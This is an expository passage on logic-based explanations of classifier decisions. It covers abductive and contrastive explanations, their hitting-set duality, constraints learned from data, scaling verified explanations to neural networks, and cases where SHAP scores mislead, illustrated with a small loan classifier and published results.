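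Even if a planner starts with an exact model of a person's beliefs, that model could become inaccurate after the first explanation, because the person could revise those beliefs in more than one way. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are both worried. Bob tells her that Charlie sleeps well because he has a coping strategy. Alice could keep the rule and make an exception for Charlie, or she could drop the rule and lose her reason to think that Diana has insomnia.

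Theories of belief revision usually recommend the smallest change. In two studies with human participants, Vasileiou and Yeoh found that people who receive an explanation tend to change their beliefs more than they need to, and do not reliably keep their if-then rules. A planner that assumed the smallest change would still have Alice's rule in $K_h$, and its next explanation might leave out the rule she had given up.

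## Can the same definition explain the output of a trained classifier?

People write a planner's rules as formulas, so we can search those formulas for an explanation. A trained classifier comes without any. It is a program that assigns each input to a class, such as "approve" or "refuse", and its behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure has set. But its computation is exact, so formulas can describe it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, used this to turn the explanation of a classification into an abduction problem:

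- The knowledge base is a set of formulas that describe how the classifier computes its output.
- The hypothesis set contains the features of the input, each with the value it has in that input.
- The query is the class that the classifier predicts.

The formulas describe a neural network one unit at a time. A typical unit computes a weighted sum and outputs it, or outputs zero if the sum is negative. Ignatiev and colleagues write the sum as $y - s$, where neither number is negative, and add a switch that forces one of the two to be zero, so $y$ is the unit's output. Solvers for linear constraints with switches can reason about a whole network in this form.

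### Which features fix the class?

A classifier with three yes-or-no features is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a bank's classifier approves a loan if the applicant has a permanent job ($x_1$) and a regular income ($x_2$), or has a guarantor ($x_3$):

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3$$

Nadia has a permanent job and a regular income but no guarantor. Her input is $(1,1,0)$, and the classifier approves her loan.

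An abductive explanation of a classification is a subset-minimal set $X$ of features that fixes the class whatever values the other features take. If the input is $v$ and its class is $c$, the condition on $X$ is

$$\text{for every input } x: \quad \bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i) \rightarrow f(x) = c$$

The table goes through all eight subsets of Nadia's features.

| Values we keep | An input with these values that the classifier refuses |
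|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) |
| job | (1,0,0) |
| income | (0,1,0) |
| no guarantor | (0,0,0) |
| job, no guarantor | (1,0,0) |
| income, no guarantor | (0,1,0) |
| job, income | there is none |
| all three | there is none |

The only abductive explanation is therefore $\{x_1, x_2\}$. Nadia's job and income guarantee the approval, with or without a guarantor.

The consistency condition holds automatically. Nadia's input gives a model of the classifier's formulas in which all her feature values are true, so every subset of those values is consistent with the formulas.

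Every hypothesis here is a known fact about Nadia, so the result is also a kind of justification, if we take the classifier's formulas for granted. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, mention a recent controversy over how such explanations relate to logic-based abduction. The explanations meet both conditions of the definition, although we are looking for the known facts that matter rather than an unknown cause.

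As elsewhere in ordinary logic, only the skeptical reading of "follows" is nontrivial. The classifier approves Nadia's own input, which is consistent with every subset of her features, so every subset would be a credulous explanation, even the empty one.

### What would change the class?

A contrastive explanation of a classification is a subset-minimal set $Y$ of features such that changing only those features can change the class. (For ontologies, the same term meant a comparison of two conclusions.) The condition on $Y$ is

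$$\text{for some input } x: \quad \bigwedge_{i \notin Y} (x_i = v_i) \wedge f(x) \neq c$$

Nadia's approval has two contrastive explanations, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$. If she lost only her permanent job, her input would be $(0,1,0)$, and if she lost only her income, it would be $(1,0,0)$. The classifier refuses both inputs. Gaining a guarantor would not change the decision.

Changing a set of features can change the class exactly when the remaining features, kept at their present values, are a credulous explanation of "some other class".

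Each kind of explanation determines the other. The abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa, which is the same duality that diagnosis programs use. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* established this for classifiers in the 2020 paper of that name. Three inputs to the loan classifier illustrate it:

| Input | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
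|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | approve | $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$ |
| (0,1,0) | refuse | $\{x_1, x_3\}$ | $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_3\}$ |
| (1,1,1) | approve | $\{x_1, x_2\}$, $\{x_3\}$ | $\{x_1, x_3\}$, $\{x_2, x_3\}$ |

To prove the duality, suppose an abductive explanation shares no feature with some contrastive one. We could then change the class while keeping every feature that guarantees it, which is a contradiction. Conversely, if a set of features includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, the features outside the set contain no complete contrastive explanation, so changing them cannot change the class.

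A contrastive explanation guarantees only that some change works. If a feature has many values, such as a person's occupation, one new value may change the class while another does not. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore define a stronger kind, which specifies both the new values and the old values that must stay. For example, Omar's input is $(0,1,0)$. Giving him a permanent job produces Nadia's input, for which job and income together guarantee approval. So if Omar had a permanent job and kept his current income, the classifier would approve his loan whether or not he found a guarantor. The construction works in general, by combining a contrastive explanation of the original input with an abductive explanation of the changed one.

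### Inputs that cannot occur

The definition counts every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. Nadia's job alone was not enough for approval, and one counterexample was $(1,0,0)$, a permanent job without a regular income. If that combination is impossible, we can add the constraint $x_1 \rightarrow x_2$ to the knowledge base. Every remaining input with $x_1 = 1$ also has $x_2 = 1$, so the classifier approves it, and $\{x_1\}$ is now an abductive explanation. It is also the only contrastive explanation, because Nadia can no longer lose her income and keep her job.

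*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) extracts such constraints from the training data. Its program looks for short if-then rules that have no exceptions in the data, such as "husbands are married". On test data, the rules were over 99% accurate on average. The table shows the average size of the smallest explanations for one type of neural network on four data sets.

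| Data set | Abductive, without rules | Abductive, with rules | Contrastive, without rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| compas (reoffending) | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| lending (loans) | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| recidivism (reoffending) | 7.01 | 4.01 | 1.42 | 1.82 |

Rules that exclude impossible inputs can make abductive explanations shorter, because they need to hold for fewer inputs, and contrastive explanations longer, because there are fewer inputs to change to. Suppose a classifier predicts a high income for anyone married and a low income for unmarried men who are not husbands. Changing only a separated man's marital status to "married" raises the prediction, but the changed input describes a married man who is not a husband. If the rules exclude this combination, his marital status and relationship have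 to change together.

A rule that has no exceptions in the data may still be false for the next applicant. Yu and colleagues address this with a procedure that finds which rules an explanation depends on, so that a user who doubts one of them can reject both the rule and the explanation.

Constraints can also produce explanations unrelated to how the classifier works. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives an example that fits the loan features. A second classifier flags every applicant without a permanent job and ignores everything else. If an applicant has neither a permanent job nor a regular income, "no permanent job" explains the flag. "No regular income" also explains it, even though the classifier never uses income, because the constraint rules out a permanent job for anyone without a regular income.

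To eliminate superfluous explanations, Cooper and Amgoud prefer those that cover more of the possible inputs. "No permanent job" covers applicants with and without a regular income, whereas "no regular income" covers only those without, so the second explanation is dropped. This preference for the weakest hypothesis is again semantic minimality. It makes explanations considerably harder to compute, and Cooper and Amgoud suggest checking only a sample of the inputs when this is too slow. The explanations of different decisions may then no longer be consistent with each other.

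### One solver call per feature

A program can find an abductive explanation with the same deletion method used for justifications. It starts with all the feature values and leaves them out one at a time, using a solver to check whether the classifier's formulas and the remaining values are consistent with a different class. If they are not, the program removes the value permanently. Otherwise, it keeps it.

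For Nadia, the solver finds $(0,1,0)$ when the program leaves out the job and $(1,0,0)$ when it leaves out the income. It finds nothing when the program leaves out the missing guarantor, so $\{x_1, x_2\}$ remains. The method needs one solver call per feature, and its result is subset-minimal because ordinary entailment is monotonic.

The order of the features can determine the result. For the input $(1,1,1)$, starting with $x_1$ leads to $\{x_3\}$, and starting with $x_3$ leads to $\{x_1, x_2\}$. A program can guarantee the smallest explanation by using the hitting-set method for abduction, but this may take exponentially many solver calls.

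The calls themselves can be slow, depending on the classifier. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) surveys earlier work and lists decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers among those for which finding one explanation takes polynomial time. Random forests and neural networks are harder, since finding an explanation with at most a given number of features is $\Sigma_2$-hard for them, as *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes.

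### From 20 units to 230,000

In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on neural networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. On data sets with 9 to 32 features, finding an explanation usually took less than a second, and explanations kept about 60% of the features on average. In one test, the networks predicted the party of US congressmen from their votes on 16 issues. For one Republican, three to five votes were enough to fix the prediction, but which votes these were differed among four separately trained networks.

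Images were much harder to explain. The researchers used networks that distinguished only two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, in pictures of 784 pixels each. An explanation took about 53 seconds and kept 64% of the pixels on average. The program tried to delete pixels from the top left to the bottom right, so it tended to remove the top of the picture and keep the bottom. The result was logically correct but did not show why the digit looked like a 1. Trying the pixels far from the centre first gave more reasonable explanations.

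Recent programs handle far larger networks by weakening the guarantee. They consider only inputs near the given one, in which no feature differs from its original value by more than a small number $\varepsilon$. Pixels outside the explanation may then vary slightly but not freely. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, report these averages for handwritten digits, where an $\varepsilon$ of 1 would cover the whole range from black to white:

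| Units that can switch off | $\varepsilon$ | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds | 100 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds | 100 |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes | 10 |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes | 3 |

On the two larger networks, the solver often ran out of time, and the explanations are not guaranteed to be minimal. Earlier methods kept a pixel whenever this happened. On the largest network, that took about four hours per image and kept 452 pixels without finding a single counterexample, so it was unclear whether any of those pixels mattered. De Palma and colleagues instead labelled such pixels "unknown" and let them vary in all later tests, which makes counterexamples easier to find. Of the 457 pixels for the largest network, about 207 had a counterexample and the other 249 or so were unknown.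 In one picture, the pixels with counterexamples showed a recognisable way of turning the digit into another, whereas the conventional explanation was too large to be meaningful.

Another way to save time is to delete many features at once. Testing them separately isn't enough. For the input $(1,1,1)$, we can leave out the job or the guarantor without affecting the approval, but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on how much each feature could help a rival class, and deletes a group of features only if these limits add up to less than the predicted class's lead.

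On one network for traffic signs, Boumazouza and colleagues' program kept 322 features on average and took 7 seconds, compared with 338 features and 185 seconds for an established program, VeriX+. On another, it kept more features than VeriX+ (333 against 313). Because the limits are only estimates, the quick version can keep features that aren't needed, but it never deletes a needed one. The program also produced explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network on which exact methods are too slow.

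Explanation lengths are comparable only for the same $\varepsilon$. If no change within $\varepsilon$ alters the class, the empty set is an explanation, even if slightly larger changes would. An explanation may therefore be short only because $\varepsilon$ is small.

### Explanations that hold most of the time

An explanation that covers every input may be longer than a person can take in. A probabilistic explanation only has to lead to the same class with probability at least $\tau$, a threshold we choose, when we draw the other features at random. Suppose each of Nadia's other features is equally likely to be yes or no. If we fix only her job, the classifier approves three of the four possible inputs, or 75%, so her job alone is enough of an explanation when $\tau = 0.7$.

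This depends on the distribution of applicants. If only one in ten had a regular income and one in ten had a guarantor, the job alone would lead to approval 19% of the time.

Deletion also becomes less reliable, because keeping an additional feature can lower the probability. If the program tries to delete the features in order, it keeps Nadia's job and income, since deleting either one while "no guarantor" remains lowers the probability to 50%. It then deletes "no guarantor" and stops at $\{x_1, x_2\}$, although the job alone would have been enough.

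### Pixels, prototypes and concepts

Even a short list of pixels may mean little to a person. Some researchers therefore look for sufficient conditions on a network's internal representation of the image, where a single number may stand for something recognisable. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, do this for networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are typical parts of training images. In their example, a network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes:

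| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Multiplying and adding gives 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. The prototype with the highest similarity, here the royal's beak, is the usual explanation for such a network, but it is not sufficient for the prediction. If the similarities to the emperor's beak and neck patch were 6 and 7, the royal's beak would still have the highest similarity, but the network would predict an emperor penguin, by 137 to 115. One abductive explanation consists of the similarity to the royal's beak and the low similarities to the two emperor prototypes. With those three fixed, the network predicts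 a royal penguin for any values of the other two between 0 and 8. Another consists of the similarities to the royal's beak, the emperor's beak and the royal's crests.

The labels in the table are only there to help the reader. Training produces prototypes without names, so a person has to decide what each one depicts, and the logical guarantee doesn't cover that judgement.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) start with a list of words that name concepts. They use CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to find a direction for each word in the network's internal representation. They then look for a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are erased. For some pictures that the network correctly classified as ships, "harbour" was sufficient, and for some pictures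 of deer, "forest" was. These results show a user that the network may be relying on the background.

Checking every combination of concepts would take exponential time. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction. Each test then needs only one run of the network's final part. They present evidence for the assumption, but the guarantee depends on it and on how cleanly they can erase a concept, since erasing one may weaken others.

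Another objection is that abductive explanations describe what a classifier computes but not how. The basic definition refers only to inputs and classes, so two networks that assign the same class to every input have the same explanations, however different they are inside. Prototypes and concepts only partly answer this objection, because they show which internal features are sufficient for the class but not how the network computes those features from the pixels. This may not matter to Nadia, but an engineer who wants to repair the network would need to know more.

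### Scores that can mislead

Many widely used tools score each feature's importance. The best known, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It measures how much the average output changes when we fix a feature at its value in the input, then averages this change over all the orders in which we could fix the features.

Létoffé and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a model that has two features and a numerical output:

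| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input $(1,1)$, the output is 1. The only abductive explanation is $\{x_1\}$, because the output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. The average output is 0.75 over all four rows, 1 if we fix $x_1$, 1.25 if we fix $x_2$, and 1 if we fix both. The SHAP scores are therefore

$$x_1: \ \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1.25) = 0 \qquad\quad x_2: \ \tfrac{1}{2}(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

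The feature that fixes the output has a score of zero, while the irrelevant one has a positive score. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that, for every even number of features from four up, there are yes-or-no classifiers with such cases. An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score.

A defender of SHAP could reply that the scores measure how features change the average output, and learning that $x_2 = 1$ does raise that average from 0.75 to 1.25. The harm comes when a user takes a score of zero to mean that a feature doesn't matter. Létoffé and colleagues keep the formula from game theory but replace the average output with a measure based on abductive explanations. For instance, if a set of features counts as 1 when it fixes the output and as 0 otherwise, $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0.

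These counterexamples don't show how often SHAP misleads people in practice. Yu and colleagues came close to measuring this by checking whether the features that SHAP scored as supporting a prediction were sufficient for it. For neural networks, these features were sufficient in 59% of cases when every combination of values counted, and in 95% when rules from the data excluded impossible combinations. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from inputs that would probably never occur. However, most of the sufficient sets were considerably larger than necessary.
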